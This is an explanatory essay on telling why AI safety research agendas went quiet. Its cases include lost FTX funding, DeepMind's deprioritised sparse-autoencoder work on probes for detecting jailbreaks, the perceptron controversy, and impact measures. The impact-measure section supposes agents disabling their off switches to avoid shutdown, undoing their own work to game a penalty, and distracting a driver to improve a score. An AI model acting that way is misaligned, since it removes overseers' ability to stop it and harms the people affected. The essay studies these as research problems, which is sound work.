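The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* aimed to show funders what others had already paid for, but conceded that "this proves to be hard". It gives exact sums where a single small group did nearly all the work, such as $74,000 for Simplex and $700,050 for Timaeus, both of which study the internal structure of models. For interpretability as a whole it lists "Millions", and for evaluations "Tens of millions?". Funding figures are therefore most precise when one team accounts for almost all of an agenda, but in those cases they add the least to what you'd learn by following the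 team.

Work inside large companies may not need grants. According to the 2023 list, Anthropic's investors paid for its work on making models reason in readable English, but the list describes the resources only as "large". A search of grant databases would miss such an agenda, however well funded. The 2025 compilers stopped collecting public funding figures, according to *Methodology*, so a missing sum in that edition is not a sign that money ran out.

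### When the funder fails

The Future Fund collapsed with FTX in November 2022. Beckstead and colleagues reported that by June of that year the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 in AI worth about $20 million. The money disappeared because the exchange collapsed, not because of the quality of the research. If an agenda's papers end in 2023, it is worth checking for its researchers in the fund's lists of grants and investments before concluding that the idea failed.

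Some grantees also had to give money back. FTX's bankruptcy estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. One of them, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, returned its FTX funds under a settlement. Certain claims could cover payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy, and the Future Fund had launched only that February, so all its grants were at risk. The estate's lawyers pursued the largest donations first and decided that the smallest probably weren't worth the cost of recovering. Of the fund's 262 grants, 119 were for less than $50,000. For their recipients, losing any hope of a second grant was probably a bigger threat than a demand for repayment.

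Not every grantee that stopped did so because of the collapse. The fund paid up to $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer course that would have finished in 2022 anyway. It also gave $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. Damage is more likely where a grant paid for research staff, because losing it can end jobs. But the list of grants can only suggest which projects the collapse might have ended. To confirm one, you'd need the researchers' own account, or at least evidence that work stopped when the money did and that no other funder stepped in.

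Ought shows why the last check matters. It had received the fund's largest published regrant (a grant recommended by an outside adviser with a budget to give away), and it kept working after FTX collapsed in November 2022. Ten months later, it spun Elicit off as a company. The collapse may have hurried that decision, but Ought's staff had already said before the collapse that they might launch more commercial products to make Elicit financially sustainable, and the board's statement doesn't mention FTX.

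If a researcher lost a grant but would resume the work with a new one, the agenda is dormant and a funder could restart it. These cases are worth searching for separately.

### What calls for proposals add

A call for proposals lists topics a funder would like to see work on. If a quiet agenda appears in one, that is evidence that the funder wants the work done, and the funder may have included it precisely because so few people were working on it. *Methodology* lists Coefficient Giving's call and the Alignment Project, a funding programme of the UK AI Security Institute, alongside surveys of existing research, so readers could easily mistake the topics in a call for the topics researchers are already working on.

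Funders who want new work don't reliably get it either. The Future Fund published examples of what it wanted, kept its application form short and advertised widely. It hoped its open call would attract people from outside its usual networks to start new projects, but Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they "didn't really get much of that". The call ended with 69 grants, 15 of them in AI. It was open for only three weeks, and one reader who followed the community closely learned of the fund in mid-April, after the deadline had passed. A poor response to a call is therefore weak evidence that nobody wants to do the work.

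A call is also a much weaker test than a direct offer to a researcher, because someone who doesn't answer it may never have seen it or may have expected to be among the 96%.

The wording of a funding call matters as much as wording does in a publication search. A call for "scalable oversight" shows demand for work on the problem but hardly any for the amplify-and-distil loop. If a call does name the quiet method, the list of awards is worth checking a year later. An award to a named researcher, with a start date, is good evidence that somebody has resumed the work, often well before the first paper appears.

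## Working out why the work stopped

Lost funding is only one reason an agenda's papers stop, and each reason calls for a different response. A team that was waiting for stronger models, for example, may need only those models.

### Eight causes and the traces they leave

The table lists eight common causes, with the traces each one should leave and the traces that would count against it.

| Cause | Traces to expect | Traces that count against it |
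|---|---|---|
| A found flaw | A counterexample or critique that names the failing step; the researchers stop defending the method | Plans to run the same method at a larger scale |
| Weak results | A published comparison in which a simpler method does as well; smaller claims in each new paper | A last paper with large gains over strong alternatives |
| A better opportunity | The same people soon publish on something else, with the same employer | A gap in everything they publish |
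| Loss of money | A grant that ended, or a funder that failed, shortly before; the organisation's other projects stop too | New grants or hiring around the time of the stop |
| Loss of people | Departures in the months before; unfinished drafts and code | The whole team still together, working on something else |
| A missing prerequisite | A stated condition, such as stronger models; results only on toy problems | No renewed interest once the prerequisite arrives |
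| Secrecy | The team keeps its staff and goes on hiring; its papers on related subjects thin out too | The researchers move publicly to unrelated work |
| Success, then absorption | Others use the method without discussing it, in software, products or papers on other subjects | Users go back to older methods |

The last column is often more useful because several causes can leave the same trace, but evidence that directly contradicts a cause usually rules it out. For example, Ought's new grants make it very unlikely that its experiments ended for lack of money.

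Finding a flaw in a method is easy to confuse with getting weak results from it. A flaw is a reason the method would fail however well someone carried it out. Weak results show only that one version did badly on particular tasks, so someone with a better version or a fairer task may still succeed.

Departures can be a result of a project's decline as well as a cause of it. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) called it unsurprising that OpenAI's Superalignment project ended once both its leaders had left, less than a year after it began. But if Leike was right that the team was already short of computing power, people left partly because of that shortage, and new leaders alone would not have saved the project.

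Secrecy is the hardest cause to detect, because its main sign is a lack of public output. Arb Research used only public information for its 2025 review and warns that its picture of the field is therefore off by an unknown factor. Job advertisements help a little, since a company is unlikely to keep hiring for work it has dropped.

Work can also stop for several reasons at once. In early 2026 the founder of a small AI safety start-up found that a friend couldn't work out how to use its app. The founder was burned out and decided to stop unless somebody funded the work, and a grant-maker then turned down a $1 million budget. Weak results, exhaustion and lack of money each explain only part of why the work stopped.

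### Why silence doesn't explain itself

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a trace, E, on the odds between two possible causes, A and B:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)].

The first bracket is the odds between the causes before anyone looked at the trace. The second compares how likely the trace is under each cause. A team almost always stops publishing when it loses its funding or finds a fatal flaw. So if E is "the papers stopped", both probabilities in the second bracket are close to 1. Their ratio is also close to 1, so the odds barely change.

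Suppose a team has published nothing for two years, for one of four reasons. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Cause | Probability at first | Chance of silence | Probability after silence | Chance of a published negative result | Probability after silence and a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak results | 40% | 95% | 41% | 40% | 80% |
| A better opportunity | 30% | 90% | 29% | 10% | 14% |
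| Loss of money | 20% | 95% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Secrecy | 10% | 98% | 10% | 2% | 1% |

The gap test can detect that public work has stopped, but it can't explain why. Two years of silence is good evidence of a stop. If a team that was still publishing as before had a 10% chance of such a gap, seeing one would shift even odds to about nine to one in favour of a stop. But the same silence changed the probability of each possible cause by little more than a percentage point at most.

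A published negative result helps distinguish a team that stopped because of weak results from one that lost its funding. In the example, the first has a 40% chance of publishing a report that its own method did badly, and the second has a 5% chance. Finding such a report raises the probability that weak results were the cause from 41% to 80%. Not finding one lowers it only to about 30%, because most teams with weak results don't publish them.

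A list of next experiments that nobody ran is a weaker clue. It suggests that the researchers still had ideas when they stopped, so it fits a loss of money better than a fatal flaw. Suppose the chance of such a list is 60% after a loss of money, 40% after a better opportunity and 30% for each of the other two causes. If there is no negative result to consider, finding a list makes loss of money and weak results equally likely, at 31% each. The figure for weak results is not much lower than 30% because a disappointed team may still publish such a list, even though it has little reason to plan more of the same. Ought, for example, published a list of improvements for "next time" after its experiments had ended, when it had plenty of money.

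Ought's list and its disappointing accuracy figures appeared in the same report, written by the same people, so multiplying in the two traces separately would wrongly treat them as independent. It is safer to estimate how likely the whole report would be under each cause.

The example also depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. If the chances of a published negative result under the other three causes were 30%, 20% and 10%, the probability that weak results were the cause would be only 54%. A reader can have some confidence in the leading cause if it stays the same across a few plausible sets of values. If it keeps changing, the traces aren't enough to identify the cause.

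### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's decision on sparse autoencoders left an unusually full set of traces. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each list, x, as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

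x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Each dᵢ is a fixed list of numbers, and fᵢ(x) is how much of it is present in x, which is zero for nearly every i. Researchers call the entries "latents" and hope each will match one concept a person can recognise. They could then find signs of deception, for example, by looking at which latents are active.

The main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were once to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic science on them, but the team deprioritised this research in March 2025. In *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) explain that nobody knows the "true" concepts in a language model, so they can't check an SAE against them. They therefore looked for a practical task to test SAEs on. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with something as hard as catching a deceptive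 model, SAEs should already make something possible that other methods don't.

The task was to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the user hides the request in a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get round a model's safety training. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. A dense linear probe can use every number in the activations, while a sparse SAE probe can use only a few latents. They expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts because, with so few inputs, it would be less likely to depend on accidental features of the training examples.

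The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, and tested on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that the training prompts did not include. Some test prompts asked only for a harmful request to be copied in capital letters, so a probe that reacted to alarming words would get them wrong.

The dense probe was almost perfect on both sets. A probe with a single latent couldn't fit the training prompts. With about 20 latents, the sparse probe fitted them well and also handled new prompts of the same kind. But it did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Dense probes also got worse on unfamiliar prompts when the researchers gave them the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant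 information.

The dense probe benefited from data cleaning that the SAEs had prompted. By looking at the latents, the researchers noticed that only the harmless training prompts included questions, and they removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Without that cleaning, the dense probe might have learned to detect question marks. SAEs had therefore been of some use, though simpler methods could perhaps have found the same faults.

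Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but said these alone did not justify a change of direction. They also cited other groups' negative results on probing, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. The few clear successes came mostly from narrow or contrived tasks. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat the alternatives.

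Not all of the other negative results were independent of the team. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had first looked promising. Two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote the DeepMind post. The paper covered many more datasets, so it adds evidence, but less than the same findings from an unconnected team would.

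In the table of causes, this case falls under weak results, with a better opportunity as a second cause. It doesn't count as a found flaw because Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their SAEs were badly trained, which someone might fix, or whether "harmful intent" is simply not a combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not help. They planned next to compare versions of a model before and after extra training, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering.

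They also wrote that they were "not committing to giving up on SAEs" and could imagine returning for a particularly important and tractable research direction, or if somebody made significant progress on the core problems. Their basic research on SAEs is therefore dormant, but an outsider would struggle to tell when either condition had been met. In the same post, they praise one new type of SAE for substantial progress on two known problems, which evidently wasn't enough for them to continue.

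### One team's stop and the rest of the field

Work on SAEs continued elsewhere in the field. Arb Research's 2025 review lists 44 outputs under sparse coding, which includes SAEs, and estimates 50 to 100 full-time workers. It gives the funders as "everyone, roughly" and lists DeepMind's post among the standing critiques. The DeepMind team's new direction had fewer people working on it, 30 to 60 according to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025).

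The 44 outputs need careful interpretation because the review covers a year that began about four months before the DeepMind post, so some of the papers came out before anyone could have reacted to it. The list also includes papers that found problems with SAEs, such as the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which count as work on the method but are a poor sign of confidence in it.

The DeepMind team's later work is better evidence of continuing demand. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe a large public collection of SAEs and related tools for Google's newer Gemma 3 models, which they say they built in response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs". All six authors had signed the March post. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, from December 2025, the team still said it had deprioritised basic research on SAEs. It had stopped trying to improve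 the method but was willing to supply the tool to people who wanted to use it.

Someone who counted the team's publications without reading its statements would probably have missed the decision, because a major SAE release nine months after the March post made the agenda look active. Someone who read only the post's title might have concluded that SAEs were finished. A student choosing a topic in 2026 would do better to look at the team's reasons for the decision. They are good grounds for avoiding another small improvement to SAEs in general, but they don't count much against using an SAE to explore a puzzling model, which Smith and colleagues still recommended.

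### Stated reasons and the perceptron controversy

Most teams don't publish the tests behind a decision to stop work. Often the only explanation is a remark someone made years later, and by then the speaker may have forgotten part of the story, be reluctant to criticise former colleagues, or have a reputation to protect.

The best-known example in AI is the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In its basic form, it multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what it can and can't do.

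The simplest limitation involves "exclusive or", where the machine should answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ, this requires

w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, θ ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so no choice of weights can also meet the last condition.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, disputes the usual history, which says that researchers gave up neural networks because proofs like this showed they could make no further progress. He argues that this account took hold because symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programs manipulate explicit symbols according to rules, was becoming established. The account helped to justify symbolic AI's position and its claim on resources. He thinks researchers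 in the area could reasonably have read the evidence in more than one way.

The dates support him, since two groups changed direction too early for a book from 1969 to have been the cause. Engineers knew by 1961 that a single layer of adjustable weights was severely limited and that extra layers would remove the limits, but nobody had a general method for training the extra layers. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried repeatedly to find one and failed. In the mid-1960s the group had its first successes with antennas that adapt to interference, so Widrow moved to those. At the Stanford Research Institute, money for a neural network project was running out by 1966, and the staff turned to a robot controlled by symbolic AI.

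Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons when the book came out. An official at the US Office of Naval Research, his main funder, later recalled that Rosenblatt had been failing to attract larger sums well before then. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. The book may well have discouraged newcomers, but funding problems and the death of the leading researcher would have damaged the agenda even without it.

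Minsky gave two accounts that are hard to reconcile. In a 1981 magazine profile, he said there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons up to 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those". In a later interview, he said the perceptron project was already "really dead" when the Stanford Research Institute changed direction in the mid-1960s. Papert (1988) admitted that he was not a neutral observer and complained that people had treated the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, when more than half of it was about surprising things perceptrons could do. By then neural networks were popular again, so he had a reason to distance himself from the verdict.

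Olazaran's explanation can make the outcome sound more political than it was. Widrow's group and the Stanford Research Institute had run into the same technical problem on their own, without symbolic AI researchers pointing it out. The evidence for this isn't only what they remembered decades later. Nils Nilsson, of the Stanford Research Institute, wrote in 1965 that no efficient way of training several layers existed.

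The work therefore stopped more because neural networks lacked a training method than because of any flaw that had been found, though money and better opportunities also contributed. Someone who understood this in 1970 would have watched for a training method instead of assuming that a proof had ruled out neural networks and never looking at them again. Nilsson later said that when his group stopped, he still thought neural networks would be useful someday.

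Widrow's work also shows that a method can outlast the agenda that produced it. His group devised a rule for adjusting the weights of a single-layer neural network, and engineers later used it in modems and to remove echoes from telephone lines. Someone searching for papers on neural networks would have found little of this later work.

### When to believe a stated reason

Researchers' own explanations of why they stopped are still useful, because researchers know about failed experiments, disagreements and rejected applications that left no public record. Anyone who ignores these explanations still has to choose between possible causes, usually with much less information. It makes more sense to consider when an explanation was written, whether anyone can check it, and whether it was convenient for the researcher.

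The March post does well on all three. The team published it when it made the decision, with enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The conclusion was also awkward for people who had spent years on SAEs. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results kept disappearing once the researchers had found a strong alternative to compare with, and adds that "we really wanted SAEs to win!" People seldom invent disappointments like this. Christiano's reasons for leaving amplification are similarly credible because he was describing limits of his own method.

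Another easy check is to compare statements from different dates. The earliest is usually the best guide to why a team stopped, and later ones to whether it means to resume. The podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, in July 2025. Wiblin described SAEs as the field's biggest bet and said they hadn't lived up to initial expectations, which matches the March post. In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the past year as a "strategic pivot" from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable progress. The three accounts are consistent, but the last makes the change sound more planned. In March, the team had said only that it would explore other areas, "at least for the short term".

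### What post-mortems add

Some people write a whole post about why their project failed. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, from December 2025, is about an event, though its title suggests the end of a research agenda. The organiser had invited people to spend up to five weeks trying to solve the hard part of alignment. About 15 of the 298 who signed up took part.

The organiser blames a disorganised start that came two weeks late, partly because of a promise to give the first 300 applicants personal feedback. Only the organiser turned out to have the time and skills to write it, and a teammate's custom reviewing software took up several days. The research guides for participants were also much harder to write than expected. Next time, the organiser plans to promise feedback to only 50 people, allow at least three months for preparation, and begin with a reading list. A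 commenter added that it would have been better to start on time and send the feedback afterwards.

The post is useful evidence about the event because it lists specific mistakes, most of them the organiser's own, along with changes an outsider could look for in the next round. By the definitions used for agendas, the programme is dormant. But the post contains almost no information about whether any of the research the programme was meant to support would have worked, so it shouldn't count as a negative result for those ideas.

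The explanation is also convenient for somebody who wants to try again, since "largely due to fixable mistakes" is what a future participant or donor would hope to read. The late start probably drove people away, but the organiser had no punctual round to compare it with, and some of the 298 were never going to be accepted. A second round that started on time would test the explanation properly.

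Post-mortems probably over-represent causes like these. An organiser who is staying in the field benefits from explaining a fixable failure, while a researcher who has lost interest or signed a confidentiality agreement has little reason to write anything.

The details of why a project stopped are often more useful than the summary. In 2023, the founder of the start-up AISafety.com published *Retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup*, attributing the failure to rapid advances in language models and the inherent difficulties of start-ups. Those reasons could apply to nearly any failed AI company, so they do little to identify the cause. In the comments, the founder added that the project had partly rested on a theory that some weaknesses of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, showed that language models in general couldn't reason strategically. The founder now considered that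 theory false. Anyone thinking of reviving the project can check the theory against current models before contacting the founder.

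## A full assessment: impact measures

In his 2023 Graveyard, Gavin guessed that impact measures had turned into work on power aversion. Checking that guess means defining the method, counting the papers, finding out where the authors and funding went, and looking for anyone who continued the work. Impact measures suit a full assessment because the researcher most associated with them has published reflections on the work at known dates.

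### How the penalties work

Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption that an agent doesn't need to cause to achieve its objective. Knocking over a vase while crossing a room is a side effect under this definition, but breaking eggs to make an omelette is not. An impact measure's penalty should therefore be large enough to stop the agent from knocking over the vase, but not so large that it won't make the omelette.

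*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treated the choice of baseline separately from the choice of how to measure the current state's deviation from it.

The simplest d asks whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. But an agent that breaks one vase can't get back, and neither can an agent that breaks a hundred, so both pay the same. Relative reachability instead adds up everything the agent has put out of reach:

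d(c; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(c; x), 0).

S is the set of all possible states, and R(b; x) is how easily the agent could get from state b to state x. R is 1 if the agent is already at x, gets smaller the more steps the agent needs, and is 0 if the agent can never reach x.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer path pushes it to the right. The agent can't exactly undo even the push to the right, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it, so the simple measure gives both moves the maximum penalty. Relative reachability penalises the push into the corner more, because it makes every arrangement with the box anywhere else impossible.

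Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, looked at goals, not states. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal perfectly, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Writing R(s, a) for the task reward and ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are

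Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

Suppose the box world has three auxiliary goals, with invented values of 10, 8 and 2 if the agent does nothing. Pushing the box into the corner changes them to 4, 8 and 3. The changes add up to 6 + 0 + 1 = 7, which becomes 0.35 after dividing by the scale of 20. With λ at 0.67, the paper's default, the push reduces the agent's reward by 0.23. Pushing the box right only lowers the first goal from 10 to 9, which reduces the reward by 0.03. Reaching the real goal gives a reward of 1, and a two-step detour lowers that by less than 0.01 at the paper's discount of 0.996 per step. The agent therefore takes the detour without having been told anything about boxes.

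The third goal became easier in the corner case, and the agent was penalised for that too. Turner and colleagues penalised gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch improves its prospects on almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

They argue that random goals work because goals are correlated. Wrecking expensive equipment makes most goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer meant to specify. In the box world, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. The weight λ must still be chosen carefully, because reaching the real goal ends the episode and the agent can no longer pursue any of the auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for that last step is therefore exactly 1, and if λ is above 1, the agent never finishes its task.

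### Objections and replies

Most of the early technical argument was about the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

Comparing the world with one where the agent never acted solves that problem but creates another, called offsetting. Suppose the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase before it falls off a conveyor belt and breaks. The vase is broken in the comparison world, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Its best strategy is to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

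Turner and colleagues proposed stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The objection was that this misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, and waiting a step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, although disabling the switch changed the outcome by 250. To address this, they proposed simulating both branches several steps ahead, with the agent taking no further action in either, and comparing the results.

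"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" tested seven agents in five gridworlds. Depending on the gridworld, the agent had to avoid trapping a box, avoid bumping into a person, accept shutdown, avoid undoing its own work to offset its impact, or leave a moving pallet alone.

| Agent | Baseline | What it pays for | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, looking ahead | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | None |
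| AUP, not looking ahead | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | Shutdown |
| AUP, looking ahead | Starting state | Gains and losses | Shutdown, interference |
| AUP, looking ahead | Inaction throughout | Gains and losses | Offsetting |
| AUP, looking ahead | Stepwise inaction | Losses only | Shutdown |
| Relative reachability | Inaction throughout | Losses only | Shutdown, offsetting |
| No penalty | None | Nothing | Box, person, shutdown |

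The results are stronger evidence about baselines than about which measure is better. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and a penalty on gains. Krakovna and colleagues later revised their paper to use a stepwise baseline, and found that both measures then avoided the three bad incentives they had tested for. The tests all used tiny worlds built to produce particular failures, and the agents that looked ahead had perfect models of those worlds.

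Soon after Turner proposed AUP, a critic raised a deeper objection in forum discussions, arguing that no impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an agent do anything useful. Turner replied that nobody had yet described a catastrophe that would count as low impact. Another reply was that an impact measure doesn't have to be independent of human values, only easier to specify than those values as a whole. Gridworld experiments couldn't settle the dispute, because the critic's claim covered every possible measure.

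AUP protects the agent's own ability to achieve goals, as a stand-in for people's. Protecting people's abilities directly might backfire if the agent judges those abilities by what people believe they can achieve. In Turner's example, a driver is heading for a cliff. Noticing the cliff would lower the driver's estimate of what he can achieve, so the AI scores better by distracting him. Turner accepted that the formulas weren't good enough to use as an explicit objective.

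Scaling was the most practical worry. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, so a million states require a trillion values. AUP only has to learn values for its auxiliary goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in a larger and more chaotic game, where the agent had to destroy some patterns and leave other, fragile ones alone. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent finished the task and avoided many of the side effects, with modest overhead.

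Five years later, *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still described impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require someone to observe the state of the world. This understates the 2020 result but seems right about language-model agents, because it is hard to see how anyone would list the possible states of a company's computer systems or learn the best achievable score on a random goal within them.

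### The publication record

The search terms were "impact measure", "side effects", "low impact", "attainable utility" and "mild optimisation". Searching for "mild optimisation", which means getting an agent to settle for a good enough result, found no further projects. A comment under *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* treats it as a neighbouring concept, so it is better to track it as a separate agenda. "Utility preservation" produces a false match with *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), where the utility is the agent's own reward function, which the agent avoids rewriting.

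A project counts here if it proposes, tests or applies a general way of avoiding side effects. Repeat reports of a project don't count. For example, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* isn't counted because it is a DeepMind blog post summarising relative reachability and AUP.

The list begins in June 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which Amodei and colleagues considered limiting an agent's control over future states. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein wrote about low-impact AI, and a DeepMind team released the gridworlds that include the box. Relative reachability, AUP, a method for asking the user which side effects matter, and another set of gridworlds all date from 2018. In a talk, Krakovna (2019) lists most of these projects, along with a 2019 method for inferring people's preferences from the state the world is in when the agent encounters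 it. The other 2019 project is Turner's illustrated series on the concept of impact, which includes *Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019).

The experiment in the larger game dates from 2020. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, introduced a new approach the same year, which rewards an agent for staying able to do tasks that someone might give it later.

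| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New projects | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Interviews, theses and reviews | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four items in the second row may have made the agenda look busier than it was, because they mostly go over earlier work. AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, interviewed Krakovna about side effects in May 2021 and interviewed Turner in September. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has a chapter on AUP, and *Low impact agency* (2023) reviews the subject. The zeros in the first row mean only that these searches found nothing, and a search of robotics and planning journals would probably raise some of them.

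Turner and Krakovna led five of the projects, the first in June 2018 and the last at the end of 2020. Counting from the first, the gap test gives (2.5/8.3)⁴, or about 0.008, for a steady rate, and 0.0007 if output should have grown by 20% a year. Treating Turner's illustrated series as part of the 2018 project would raise the 0.008 to 0.03. Their output therefore almost certainly fell. If the rate was already declining, the test gives between 0.17 and 0.29, depending on the month of Turner's first AUP post, so the dates alone can't show that the work stopped completely.

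The test would have misled someone who applied it to the whole agenda at the end of 2024. By then, ten projects had followed the 2016 paper, and the last was four years old. The steady-rate value was about 0.002. Starting from even odds, that would have left about a 3% chance that the agenda was still going. Three new projects appeared in the next 22 months. The rate had indeed fallen, but the test doesn't allow for an agenda that stops and then restarts. Counting the 2023 review as a project would have raised the steady-rate value to 0.08 and made a reader more cautious.

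This agenda had been quiet before. A forum survey of the five years after Armstrong first suggested research on impact measures covered only four papers, including the original.

The agenda's share of the field is harder to estimate. One project in 2025 is about 0.1% of the 800 links in Arb Research's review for that year, though the two counts come from different searches. There is no comparable total for 2018 to 2020, when the agenda was busiest, so we can't tell how far its share has fallen.

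### What the authors did next, and why

Turner dates his work on low-impact AI from spring 2018 to June 2022. From 2019 he also worked on proofs that many different goals give an agent reason to seek power. He then moved to shard theory, which holds that training gives an AI many drives that depend on the situation rather than one fixed goal. Later he worked on steering models by editing their internal activations. He was at Google DeepMind by November 2023. Arb Research's review lists him and Krakovna among DeepMind's safety researchers in 2025, and one of Turner's papers that year was about steering Gemini, Google's main language model. The review lists Armstrong for work on defending models against jailbreaks.

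Turner's statements became less confident over the years. When he finished the illustrated series, after about 700 hours of work, he gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, for agents less capable than people. In the forum discussion of his 2021 interview, a commenter who was apparently Turner wrote that the idea suited small deployments, such as a warehouse robot, but was not optimistic about using it for AI that transforms society.

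In October 2024 he wrote that he had expected AI to take a longer path, through robotics and agents trained in simulated games. He thought a robot running on a language model would be unlikely to take a request to clean the room as permission to smash vases, though it might break one by misjudging the effects of its actions. He said that the low-impact work had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He could imagine AUP one day helping language-model agents check with people before taking drastic actions, but added that simply asking the agents to check might be enough.

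If he is right about the robot, the problem that AUP addressed has become less important. The penalty was designed for agents that competently pursue a badly specified objective. It does little about clumsiness, because a clumsy agent would calculate the penalty from the same wrong predictions that led it to break the vase.

Turner has also added a warning to his original AUP post that it wrongly treats a reward function as specifying an agent's goal. He now thinks that rewards shape an agent's habits during training, and that the agent need not end up pursuing reward. This weakens the case for training with R_AUP, since an agent trained on the penalty may not care about avoiding impact. This matters less if software uses the penalty to choose between actions after training.

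When Turner looked back on his PhD in 2022, a fellow researcher, apparently Krakovna, commented that they had also moved on and that impact measures weren't very useful for alignment except for clearing up confusion. Neither the commenter nor Turner, in his later reflections, gave offsetting, baselines or the computation required as a reason for stopping. They most likely stopped because they saw a better opportunity and their view of which dangers were realistic had changed.

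Lack of money is an unlikely explanation. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (a research group at Berkeley) and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative supported the 2019 paper, and the Long-Term Future Fund helped pay for the illustrated series. Krakovna and her co-authors worked at DeepMind. The grant record *Alexander Turner* shows a year-long stipend of $220,000 from January 2023 for shard theory and interpretability, so Turner could still raise money after he changed research topics.

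The early grants are also poor evidence of demand for impact measures. Habryka, who recommended a grant for Turner, wrote that he thought the research was very unlikely to make much concrete progress on the core alignment problems. He recommended the grant because of how Turner worked, and had checked that other researchers he trusted were excited about the topic.

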